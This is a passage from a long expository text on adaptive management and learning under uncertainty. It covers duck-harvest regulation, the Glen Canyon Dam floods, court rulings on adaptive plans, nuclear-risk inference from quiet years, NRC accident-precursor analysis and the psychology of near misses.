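where maxₐ means the largest value that any action can achieve. In the first term the manager learns which model is true and then picks the best action for it. In the second the manager has to pick one action for all the models together. If the same action is best under every model, the difference is zero, and research may be interesting but will not improve the decision.

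A small example puts numbers on this. A manager has two models, equally likely, and two actions:

| Action | Yield if model 1 is true | Yield if model 2 is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Over a single period, caution is the better choice, with an average payoff of 6 compared with 5 for boldness. A manager who knew the true model would be bold under model 1 and cautious under model 2, for an average payoff of (10 + 6) ÷ 2 = 8. Perfect information is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2 per period.

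Now suppose that the manager has ten periods, and that one bold trial reveals the true model. Ten cautious periods yield 60. A bold trial in the first period yields 5 on average. The manager then chooses correctly in the other nine, which yield an average of 8 each, so the expected total is 5 + 72 = 77. Compared with caution, the trial lowers the expected yield by 1 in the first period and raises it by 2 in each of the others. If the manager delays the trial by one period, the expected total falls to 75.

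The average of 77 combines a yield of 100 if model 1 is true with a yield of 54 if model 2 is true. The lower yield is only 6 less than caution would have given. Because the possible loss is so small, a trial is worthwhile even if the manager thinks model 1 is unlikely, as long as its weight is above about 13%. The answer would be different if a failed trial could cause a catastrophe instead of one lost yield.

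The example also assumes that the trial gives a clear result. If the monitoring identified the true model only 80% of the time, and the manager learned nothing more after the trial, the total would be 68, still better than 60. At 60% accuracy, even a favourable result would only raise the average yield of the bold action to 6, the same as caution. The trial would then lower the expected total without improving any later choice.

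### Passive and active management

In passive adaptive management, managers choose the action that looks best under their current weights, then update the weights when they see the result. In active adaptive management, they also consider what each action would teach them. An active manager calculates *Q* using *w*′, the weights as updated after the result. A passive manager replaces *w*′ with the current weights, *w*, and so plans as if the weights will never change.

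In the example, a passive manager expects the bold trial to yield 5 in the first period and 6 in each of the next nine, for a total of 59. He expects caution to yield 60, so he chooses it. Caution yields 6 under either model, so the result leaves the weight on each model at 50%. With no new information, he makes the same choice in every later period. He collects 60 over the ten periods and never learns whether he could have collected 100.

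Passive management does not always have this result. If the manager had started with a weight of 70% on model 1, the bold action would have averaged 7, and he would have chosen it for its immediate yield and also learned the truth. A passive manager learns when the action that looks best happens to be informative. Active management is harder to calculate because the analyst has to follow every possible set of future weights as well as every possible state. It is also harder to defend in public because it sometimes requires an agency to choose an action it expects to do worse this year.

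### Setting the limits for duck hunting

The United States has used adaptive management to set its duck-hunting limits since 1995. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service sets the outer limits for each of four flyways, the main routes of migrating birds, and the states choose their seasons within those limits. For the mallard, the most important species for hunters, the Service aims for the largest total harvest over the long term. This also protects the birds, because a population collapse would reduce future harvests.

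The list of actions is short. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), its report for the 2025 season, gives these options for the Mississippi Flyway, with the share of adult male mallards from the middle of the continent that it expects hunters to kill under each:

| Season | Days | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected harvest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 11.1% |
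| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 5.5% |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |

The rate for a closed season is above zero because Canadians would still hunt.

*Adaptive Harvest Management 2012 Hunting Season* describes four rival models of duck populations that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used for years. The models combined two views on each of two questions. The first question was whether deaths from hunting add to natural deaths (additive mortality) or whether fewer ducks then die of other causes (compensatory mortality). If a hundred ducks are shot and sixty of them would have died that winter anyway, hunting has reduced the population by only forty. The second question was how strongly crowding reduces breeding. If the effect is strong, a population thinned by hunting recovers quickly because the remaining pairs raise more young. Hunting therefore does the most lasting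 damage if mortality is additive and the effect of crowding is weak.

Each year the Service chooses a season, and each model predicts the next spring's population. Crews then count mallards from the air, along with the prairie ponds where many of them breed. Analysts raise the weights of the models that predicted well, lower the others, and calculate the best season for every combination of mallard and pond numbers. The resulting table works as a set of triggers, meaning measured values fixed in advance that oblige managers to act or to review a policy. The 2025 table assumes that the previous season was liberal. With 5 million ponds, it prescribes another liberal season if there are at least 5.25 million mallards, a moderate season at 5 million, a restrictive one at 4.5 million and closure at 4 million. The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the Service chose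 a liberal season.

### What the weights have shown

By 2003, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave a weight of 91% to the view that crowding only weakly affects breeding among mid-continent mallards. It gave additive mortality a weight of 58%, close to the 50% that a manager with no evidence would assign. Eastern mallards seemed to differ, with a weight of 70% on a strong effect of crowding. In 2006, the Service again reported a weight of 91% on a weak effect of crowding for the mid-continent birds, and still called the evidence on additive mortality equivocal.

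More recent evidence points the same way. After 25 years of the programme, Scott Boomer, a biologist at the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, said on a podcast by the conservation group Ducks Unlimited that there was some support for additive mortality and really strong support for the weak effect of crowding. The Service updated its mallard weights in 2019, and then the pandemic stopped the surveys for two years. Its report for the 2022 season still used the 2019 weights. By the 2025 season, a single integrated population model seems to have replaced the weighted set of models for mid-continent mallards. It treats both disputed questions as matters of degree and estimates the answers, with a margin of error, from all the survey and hunting data together. The Service still uses weights for some other ducks, such as scaup.

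Biologists made quick progress on how crowding affects breeding and almost none on whether hunting mortality is additive or compensatory, probably because population size has varied much more than hunting. The mid-continent population has ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 million since 1992, so biologists could compare breeding in crowded and uncrowded years. But the Service has offered liberal seasons every year since at least 1998, and it acknowledges in its report for 2025 that it has no experience with the current moderate and restrictive options. The additive and compensatory models differ most in what they predict when hunting changes. The Service is therefore in a similar position to the manager who always chooses caution, although it repeatedly chooses the most generous season.

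A few restrictive seasons would probably provide more information. But judging by the expected harvest rates, hunters would take only about half as many mallards in those years, and settling the question might not change the rules while ducks are plentiful. The value of information may have been too low to justify the experiment.

The programme has still corrected some mistaken expectations. In 2002, the Service let liberal and moderate seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. An earlier analysis had suggested that this would raise the mallard harvest rate by about two percentage points, but the increase estimated from the next two decades of data was 0.4 points. The Service cautions that only an experiment with controls and random assignment could establish the effect reliably.

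Some corrections changed the models themselves. In 2002, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adjusted its estimates of population growth, which had been 11% too high for mid-continent mallards and 16% too high for eastern ones. Reweighting models cannot remove a bias they all share, so the analysts had to change the models. They also revised the updating procedure to include sources of error it had left out.

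### Revising the programme itself

The outer loop has mostly worked through negotiation with the states. In 2003, at the request of the Flyway Councils, which represent the state wildlife agencies, the Service dropped a "very restrictive" option that differed little from the restrictive one. It also agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. In 2008 it stopped counting Alaskan birds in that population, so it needed a new threshold. In simulations, its first proposal of 5.25 million made closures 70% more frequent, so it settled on 4.75 million, which kept the strategy's performance about the same. In 2018 it replaced the mallard with four other kinds of duck as the guide for the Atlantic Flyway.

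At a meeting in 2023, the programme's working group reconsidered the whole approach. Each participant named the elements of the programme that they considered foundational, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024).

A larger administrative change followed in August 2026. Until then, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had to publish at least four documents every year to open the season, and over eight years it had issued the final rule an average of seven days before hunting began. Under its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), the Service will instead publish the limits in a memorandum every three years, or sooner if its decision rules call for a change. The annual surveys and harvest decisions continue. The Wisconsin Waterfowl Association's *WWA Town Hall Meeting Recap* claims that the Service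 is withdrawing from adaptive harvest management because it lacks resources. That claim is hard to reconcile with the new rule, although the rule does not guarantee money for surveys.

Mallard numbers have meanwhile fallen to 5.9 million, down 11% in a year and 26% below the long-term average, according to a summary of the 2026 survey on the website HuntingLife, which also forecasts liberal seasons again for 2027–28. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, scientists attribute the decline in ducks mainly to drought and the loss of wetlands rather than to hunting. If they are right, the Service can influence the population only slightly by regulating hunting. A further decline could still lead to the first moderate or restrictive season in a generation, which could provide some of the evidence on hunting mortality that the liberal seasons could not.

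## How adaptive management has fared in ecology and resource management

The duck-hunting programme is unusual in having kept fairly close to the method over three decades. Lee (1999) concluded in *Appraising Adaptive Management* that adaptive management had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems. Other reviewers have tried to count how often it has been put into practice.

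### What the reviewers counted

Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but he considered only two of these well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not find a practical experiment. Of the remaining sixteen, some ended with no visible product, and in the others planners were still refining their computer models. The sample is limited to projects Walters worked on and judged himself, but as a founder of the method he had good reason to want it to succeed.

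In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on subjects from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. He considered most of them failures because no experimental programme was ever started, and the few that did start had serious trouble with monitoring. Requiring an experiment is a strict test, which even a careful passive programme would probably fail.

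Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched scientific journals and found 1,336 relevant articles that used the term, and 316 that emphasised it. Only 61 claimed to describe a programme in operation, and these covered 54 projects. Of the projects, 27 had published quantitative results and 13 had compared their results with an underlying model. None was a fishery, although the method's founders worked largely on fisheries. Westgate and colleagues suspect that fisheries agencies publish in technical reports, which the search would have missed. Another 58 articles described programmes still being set up, so either many had just begun or many never get past planning.

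Rist, Campbell and Frost (2013), in *Adaptive management: where are we now?*, reviewed 187 papers from 2009. More than half recommended adaptive management, mostly in passing. Fifteen reported applying it, two of them only in computer models. Those fifteen described, on average, fewer than five of the eight components that Rist and colleagues looked for, and seven did not describe repeating the adaptive management cycle. Nine of the fifteen claimed success and one reported failure, but none compared its results with what another approach would have achieved, so it is hard to know whether adaptive management did better than the alternatives.

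Most of the 1,336 articles were not presented as accounts of adaptive management in practice, so the 61 that were do not represent a 5% success rate. Walters's two counts are closer to a failure rate, and they are more discouraging.

### The experimental floods at Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam in northern Arizona has controlled the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon since 1963. Its reservoir traps the sand that spring floods once carried into the canyon, and for decades its turbines released clear, cold water. The sandbars where rafters camp shrank, and several native fish declined or disappeared. In 1997 the Interior Department set up an adaptive management programme in which federal agencies, states, tribes, electricity buyers, environmental groups, anglers and rafters advise on how to run the dam.

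The planners hypothesized that sand from tributaries below the dam would build up on the riverbed over several years, so that an occasional artificial flood could lift it onto the banks. In spring 1996 the dam's operators tested this by releasing about 1,270 cubic metres of water per second for a week, roughly half the size of a typical spring flood before the dam was built. New sandbars appeared within days. Walters cited the flood as evidence that officials have much to gain from dealing wisely with uncertainty.

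The new bars were less successful than they looked, because much of their sand had come from the lower parts of older bars rather than from the riverbed, and the river soon began to wash it away. Further measurements showed that ordinary dam releases carry most new tributary sand downstream within weeks or months, so, contrary to the hypothesis, little of it builds up. A flood would therefore have to follow soon after a tributary delivered sand.

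Operators tried this in November 2004 with a 60-hour flood. Sandbars grew in the upper reach, where the new sand lay, but not farther downstream. A third flood, in March 2008, followed larger deliveries of sand and built bars along more of the canyon. It also improved conditions for young rainbow trout, an introduced species that competes with the native humpback chub and eats its young.

In 2012 the Interior Department wrote these findings into the rules for running the dam. Scientists now estimate how much sand has arrived from the Paria River, the first large tributary, and if there is enough, the Department considers a flood. Operators released five such floods between 2012 and 2018. The sand estimate is a weak trigger because the Department can decline to release a flood, as it did in 2021, when sand was plentiful but drought had left the reservoir very low. The next flood came in April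 2023.

The programme has learned less about fish. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed about 19,000 rainbow trout from the stretch of river where most of the chub live, and chub numbers rose. But in the same years drought lowered the reservoir and warmed the river, and warmer water also helps chub. Trout were also declining where nobody removed them. Westgate and colleagues point out that strict controls are impossible with one dam and one river, so researchers must compare rival models instead. The Zuni people also objected to killing so many animals in a place they hold sacred. By 2022 the reservoir was so low that warm water and smallmouth bass, a more dangerous predator than trout, were passing through the dam, and the bass began to breed below it.

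In 1997 Walters warned that small floods might restore beaches for boaters but do little for native fish, and the results so far roughly match his warning. Still, the programme disproved an assumption the original plan depended on and changed how operators run a large dam, which is more than most of the programmes in the reviews did.

### Five recurring failures

Programmes that fail tend to do so in a few ways, and an outsider can usually spot them:

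| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Nobody pays for the monitoring | The policy continues after the surveys have stopped |
| No trigger obliges a change | The plan lists measurements, but no result that would alter the policy |
| Managers fear admitting error | Forecasts are single figures, with no margin of error or rival model |
| Interests at the table block experiments | Workshops and modelling go on for years without a field trial |
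| The system changes faster than people learn about it | Results describe conditions that no longer exist |

Monitoring is expensive because an experiment needs repeated measurements under contrasting treatments, and fish or bird populations may take a decade or two to respond fully. Today's users pay, while most of the benefit goes to later managers. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Walters puts at the low end of usual practice, a benefit of $1 million in 20 years is worth only about $550,000 today. A legal mandate does not guarantee funding. California's Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to evaluating marine protected areas. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, recalls that people took great interest in choosing the areas but little in monitoring whether any of them worked.

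Even well-funded monitoring does not change policy by itself. Williams and Brown wrote in a 2013 article that one common impediment to adaptive management is the mistaken belief that a project with some monitoring is already adaptive. Unless managers decide in advance which result would change the policy, they can explain away each bad year, and anyone who would lose from a change can ask for another season of data.

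Agency staff often told Walters that they had to present policies with certainty to stay credible with politicians. Fisheries scientists, for instance, routinely reported stock estimates with more confidence than the data justified, because they expected the industry to seize on the top of any range. Delay can also be rational for an official, because action brings immediate complaints, the harm from waiting may fall on a successor, and some problems correct themselves.

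The Columbia River is the most expensive of Walters's examples. Dam operators there released extra water each spring to speed young salmon to the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. He argued that they could have saved money and learned more by releasing the extra water only every other year, but they would have had to admit that they did not know whether the policy worked.

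Experiments also threaten people who take part in management decisions. Environmental groups in Australia bitterly opposed a plan to test the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef, and argued that computer models could be used instead. Walters found that the hardest conflicts were often between different environmental interests. Water management in the Florida Everglades had created good habitat for the snail kite, a protected bird, and restoring the natural flow might damage that habitat. Groups with conflicting interests may settle on a compromise that helps nobody. At Libby Dam in Montana, Walters feared that the compromise would be a modest spring flood, which would harm trout spawning but be too small for the endangered sturgeon to breed.

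Concern for rare species can also limit experiments from the start. The Northwest Forest Plan has covered 24 million acres of federal land since 1994. Its planners put about 80% of the region into reserves and gave about 6% to ten areas where managers would have freedom to experiment (Stankey, Clark and Bormann, *Adaptive Management of Natural Resources*, 2005).

CALFED, a joint state and federal programme for the delta of California's two largest rivers, was the only failure among the fifteen applications that Rist and colleagues reviewed. It completed one cycle of adaptive management in seven years, and the delta changed before managers could learn how it worked. They worked on small areas while larger, slower changes undermined their progress. Rist and colleagues add that adaptive management assumes a stable underlying environment, which is a poor assumption under climate change.

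Several things changing at once can be as confusing as rapid change. The survival rate of British Columbia's hatchery salmon at sea fell after the mid-1970s, while hatcheries were releasing more fish and the ocean was changing. Hatchery supporters blamed the ocean, and critics suspected overcrowding. An experimental cut in releases could help settle the question, but Walters estimated that it would cost $10 million to $100 million a year in lost fishing.

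### Adaptive plans in court

In the United States, an agency that promises to adapt but does not specify what would trigger a change may lose in court. Before approving a major project, federal agencies must study its environmental effects and ensure that it will not jeopardise an endangered species. An agency that is unsure of the effects may be tempted to promise to monitor and adapt later. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, Ruhl and Fischman (2010) found that judges often endorsed adaptive management in theory but were frequently unimpressed by what agencies did in its name. They call the usual practice "a/m-lite", a watered-down version closer to ad hoc contingency planning than to planned learning.

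In 2005 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan for running the pumps that send water south from the Californian delta where the delta smelt, a small fish, lives. The plan's adaptive management process set trigger levels for the smelt at which a working group would meet, but it did not require anyone to act after that. A federal court rejected the approval in 2007 because no protective action was reasonably certain to follow. In 2011 an appeals court ruled against the Service's removal of Yellowstone's grizzly bears from the list of threatened species. Whitebark pine seeds, one of the bears' foods, were in decline, and the court held that the Service could not answer scientific uncertainty about the effects on the bears merely by invoking adaptive management.

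Agencies have also won lawsuits over adaptive management plans. In 2010 an appeals court upheld a plan for a field of up to 2,000 gas wells in Wyoming. A review of the case law by the Environmental Defense Fund (2018) found that courts tend to uphold plans that specify the monitoring and the thresholds for considering particular actions. Ruhl and Fischman add that courts uphold large-scale plans more often than small ones, and that an agency must still show that its plan will meet legal standards, however well designed its procedures are.

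Lawyers disagree about how much freedom agencies should have. Houck (2010), in *Nature or Nuture*, describes two opposing views. Ruhl regards existing legal requirements as a handicap for managers working in complex ecosystems. Bruce Pardy, another legal scholar, fears that adaptive management without legal constraints can become anything an agency wants, or in Houck's phrase "a license to kill". Fischman and Ruhl, in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, accept that the flexibility the method needs still fits poorly with the law's demands for transparency, public participation and finality. Stating in advance how the agency will respond to a trigger removes some of this conflict, because people can comment on the response before it is needed and can sue if the agency doesn't carry it out.

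### How far the defenders are right

Defenders of adaptive management reply that most of its reported failures were failures to carry the method out. Rist and colleagues argue that high costs, institutional barriers and conflicting interests obstruct management of every kind. Two other ecologists had listed nine common problems, and Rist and colleagues thought perhaps only one of them, the difficulty of experiments, was specific to adaptive management. Williams and Brown concede that there are few success stories after 40 years but describe four working programmes, including one for the horseshoe crab harvest in Delaware Bay.

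The evidence only partly supports this reply. In 18 of the 25 cases that Walters reviewed, nobody ran a large experiment, so those cases cannot show what experiments would have achieved. But if agencies so rarely get beyond planning, the method has a practical weakness, whoever is to blame. Agencies also leave out the parts that learning depends on, such as long-term monitoring and openly admitting doubt. If defenders dismiss every failure as not really adaptive management, no evidence could count against the method.

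Nobody has yet compared similar places managed with and without the full method of adaptive management, a comparison that would settle whether it improves outcomes. Simulations are the nearest substitute, and Rist and colleagues describe two with different results. In one, active learning had only a small benefit over passive learning. In the other, the benefit was significant when uncertainty was high and managers had time to use what they learned.

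Some failures come from the method itself. To find out whether fishing or the environment drives changes in Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have to allow heavy fishing to continue while the stock declined, and Walters agreed that this would be too costly and risky. In *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai therefore propose explicit criteria for deciding when the method suits a problem.

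Walters considered the worst situations to be those in which managers cannot undo a step, and he advised them to look for a reversible trial first. His example was the nuclear power plants on the Hudson River, which drew in fish larvae with their cooling water. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost $1 billion. The operators could instead have timed their refuelling shutdowns to coincide every second year and compared the fish in years with more and less pumping. This would have cost several million dollars a year. If there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would order the towers, the expected cost of refusing to experiment was $100 million.

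## Learning when failure is rare and cannot be allowed

Managers can learn by trial and error only when the errors are tolerable. On the Hudson, a failed refuelling experiment would only have wasted money and killed some fish larvae. A government cannot find out how stable its nuclear deterrent is by pushing it until it fails, and the barriers of a waste repository will start to fail thousands of years after its designer has died, too late for the designer to learn from the failure.

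### What learning by trial assumes

Learning by trial and error depends on getting results in time to affect a later decision, surviving any error, and being able to undo the step that caused it. A cook who oversalts a soup can taste the mistake right away, harms nobody, and can correct it by adding water.

The harm from some technologies appears too late to guide their early use. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, usually appears twenty to fifty years after a worker breathes in the fibres, so a factory that began exposing people in 1950 could still have had a clean record in 1965. A country that discovers its nuclear deterrence policy was wrong may not survive to revise it. Other steps cannot be undone, such as publishing the genetic sequence of the smallpox virus.

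David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that late results and irreversible steps tend to go together. He called this tension between knowledge and control the dilemma of control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his argument that by the time people discover the harm, the technology is often "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that it is extremely difficult to control. In one of his examples, a British royal commission of the 1900s thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Tar dealt with the dust, but smog and towns that nobody could cross without a car came later.

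Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose errors they can find quickly and correct cheaply. This advice helps those who are still choosing a technology more than those who have inherited one.

Waiting for better knowledge may not help either. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a related problem in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters argued in 1993 that as long as the safe catch from a fishery is uncertain, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range of estimates. The fishery then declines despite laws to protect it.

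### Trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worried about people who refuse to risk any mistakes. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to American Scientist, responded to the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania days after it happened. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote, and he argued that forbidding any trial without a guarantee against error would stop every new activity, including nuclear power. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

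His argument rests on the distinction between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, and resilience, which means recovering from them after they occur. Far more harms are possible than ever happen, so a society that tries to prevent them all will spend heavily on dangers that never arrive and have less left for those nobody foresaw. On this view, safety comes from correcting errors over many trials, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.

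The history of the steam boiler supports him. Boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. In 1905 one exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58. The state passed a boiler law two years later, American engineers agreed on a national code within a decade, and explosions became rare. Each disaster was terrible for one town, but the industry and its inspectors survived to learn from it.

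Wildavsky allowed exceptions to the argument. In the letter he recommended a balance, with precautions against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever threatened to dominate energy supply. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already accepted that people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) keeps the exception, although it argues that resilience is usually the better strategy. How many technologies the exception should cover remains an open question.

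### When a failed trial ends the process

Changing the earlier example of the bold and cautious manager shows why the exception matters. The two models are still equally likely, caution still yields 6 in every period, and boldness still yields 10 if model 1 is true. But if model 2 is true, boldness now loses 100 and ends the process.

Over *T* periods, caution yields 6*T*. A bold first trial yields 10*T* if model 1 is true and −100 if model 2 is true, for an average of 5*T* − 50. That is below 6*T* for every *T*, so the experiment is never worth running. Over ten periods, caution yields a certain 60, while the bold trial has an expected total of zero.

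The size of the loss matters less than the ending. Suppose instead that the failed trial costs 100 but the manager survives and goes back to caution:

| If the bold trial fails | Expected total with the trial | Trial beats caution |
|---|---|---|
| It yields 0 and the manager continues | 8*T* − 3 | From 2 periods |
| It costs 100 and the manager continues | 8*T* − 53 | From 27 periods |
| It costs 100 and the process ends | 5*T* − 50 | Never |

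A manager with a long enough future can recover a large loss by using what they learned from the trial. But when failure ends the process, a longer future makes the trial less attractive because there is more to lose. For ten periods, the weight the manager would need to place on model 1 before trying rises from about 13% in the original example to 80%, and it is at least 60% for any horizon.

Wildavsky objected that analysts who recommend extra conservatism count the same danger twice, since a proper assessment already weighs how bad each outcome would be. His objection doesn't apply to the example, because the cautious choice has the better average outcome even without any extra weight on bad outcomes.

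The example assumes that caution is safe. If caution carried its own yearly chance of the same catastrophe, the manager would have to compare the two dangers, and a single risky step might be better than waiting indefinitely. The dispute over abolishing nuclear weapons involves this kind of choice.

### What quiet years show

If nobody may run the experiment, it is tempting to rely on the record. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a period of 81 years. Suppose that the chance of use has been the same throughout, at a yearly rate λ. The probability of *n* years without use is then

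P(no use in *n* years) = e^(−λ*n*)

The 81-year record without nuclear use rules out very little. If the annual rate were above roughly 3 ÷ *n*, the chance of going *n* years without nuclear use would be less than 5%. For 81 years, this makes the highest reasonably plausible rate about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use within the next century would be more than 97%.

The record also provides little evidence about which of two lower rates is correct. The probability of 81 quiet years is about 44% at a rate of 1% a year and about 92% at 0.1%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower rate. Someone who began with equal weights on the two rates would now put about 67% on the lower one. In the duck example, a single spring survey changed the weights by more than that.

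Reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the lower rate would take about 333 years without nuclear use, until 2278. A single use of a nuclear weapon in 81 years would be far more informative, turning odds of 2 to 1 for the lower rate into nearly 5 to 1 for the higher.

Even these figures are generous, because the rate has surely changed. One state had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, so a year without nuclear war in the 1950s may be weak evidence about the risk in the 2030s. A war that killed nearly everyone would also leave few people to study the record, so most people who ever study such a record will find no such war in it.

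Reactors are easier to learn about than nuclear deterrence because about 440 of them operate worldwide, adding 440 reactor-years of experience each calendar year, while deterrence is a single system that adds only one year. A record of about 3,300 reactor-years without an accident would be 20 times as likely if the accident rate were 0.01% per reactor-year as it would be if the rate were 0.1%. The world's reactors accumulate that many reactor-years in less than eight years.

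### Learning from partial failures

When disasters are too rare to count, people can count near misses, which are events in which some but not all of the failures needed for a disaster occurred. Suppose a plant faces a potentially disastrous event once a year and has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. All three will fail about once in 1,000 years, exactly two about once in 37 years, and exactly one about once in four years. Within a working lifetime, an operator who records every failure can estimate the chance of a disaster.

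The Three Mile Island accident showed the consequences of ignoring such events. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators closed off the leak after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake when their own valve stuck open.

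According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a review group had already advised the agency in 1978 to have analysts examine possible precursors of serious accidents as they appeared, and the inquiry after Three Mile Island called for the same thing across the industry. The NRC then set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

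A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, fully reviews about 100 to 200 reports from plant operators each year and screens out about 85% of all reports. For each remaining event, an analyst enters the failed equipment into a computer model of that plant and recalculates the probability of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. If something had already gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability that core damage would have followed. If a part was only out of order, the result is how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event is a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

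An event counts as a precursor if its calculated risk of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that risk is at least one in a thousand. Most precursors are mundane. In one of the NRC's cases from 2024, a backup diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State leaked oil through a failed gasket. It was rated white, which the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines as a risk between one in a million and one in 100,000.

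In one of the significant cases, in 1996, a transformer at Catawba in South Carolina shorted out during a storm and cut the outside power. A backup generator started, but its breaker would not close, and one of the reactor's essential electrical circuits had no power for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. The most recent significant case, as of July 2024, was at Davis-Besse in 2002, where workers found that the lid of the reactor vessel had corroded. Analysts calculated a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

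The programme lists seven significant precursors from June 1985 onwards. If the models are right, there was about a 3% chance that at least one would have led to core damage. Analysts could not have estimated this chance from an accident-free record alone.

However, the models may be wrong. Most plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, and not all of them included earthquakes until the end of 2017. Analysts assess whatever the models omit more roughly, and they do not evaluate security events. Operators usually do not have to report the failure of one part of a duplicated system, so analysts can miss some dangerous combinations of failures.

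A shared cause is harder to allow for. If a flood disabled all three safeguards in the earlier example once every 200 years, the disaster would happen about every 167 years instead of every 1,000, and the routine record of single failures would not reveal the added risk. In 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators.

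### Why people read near misses as successes

People learn from a near miss only if they recognise it as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, but judged the manager who failed quite differently.

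In later experiments, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, using estimates of how likely its wheels were to suffer damage. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer at the same stated odds, without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This suggests that giving managers better statistics would not fully correct the problem.

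People commonly judge a decision by its result, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. The classic 1988 experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 and found an effect in the same direction.

A near miss is some evidence that a safeguard works if the safeguard prevented the disaster, but if luck prevented it, the danger was real and may have been greater than people thought. Insulating foam struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the strike that destroyed Columbia in 2003, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Even if each strike had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of seven harmless strikes in a row would have been 48%.

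The wording of a warning can change how people respond. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig, and found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, adds that people who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. She also cites a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state. The wasted effort played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached, which counts against a simple story of complacency.

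Organisations can influence what their staff report. A study of NASA, described by BYU News, found that staff recorded more near misses when leaders emphasised both safety and the project's importance. Columbia flew during a period of low reporting. Outsiders also depend on openness. Chatham House argues that secrecy about nuclear weapons accidents keeps states from learning from them.

### Testing parts and simulating the whole

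Engineers can also test small components to failure, for example by burning a cable, crushing a fuel container or repeatedly opening a valve until it wears out. Showing with 95% confidence that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million, so engineers usually combine two parts that each fail once in 1,000 uses and multiply the probabilities. This is valid only if nothing makes both parts fail together.

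A part can also pass every test and then fail in a new setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software became too large for the space programmers had given it. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after launch.

Simulation lets people experiment repeatedly with failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. Airline pilots use it to practise handling engine failures. But a simulator includes only what its makers thought of and understood. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that it had needed to correct its simulator software, which could not reproduce some of the flight conditions involved. Managers can check a simulation against small failures that have occurred, so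 near-miss records are valuable here too, but its predictions about a large failure are still extrapolations.

### Where control has worked

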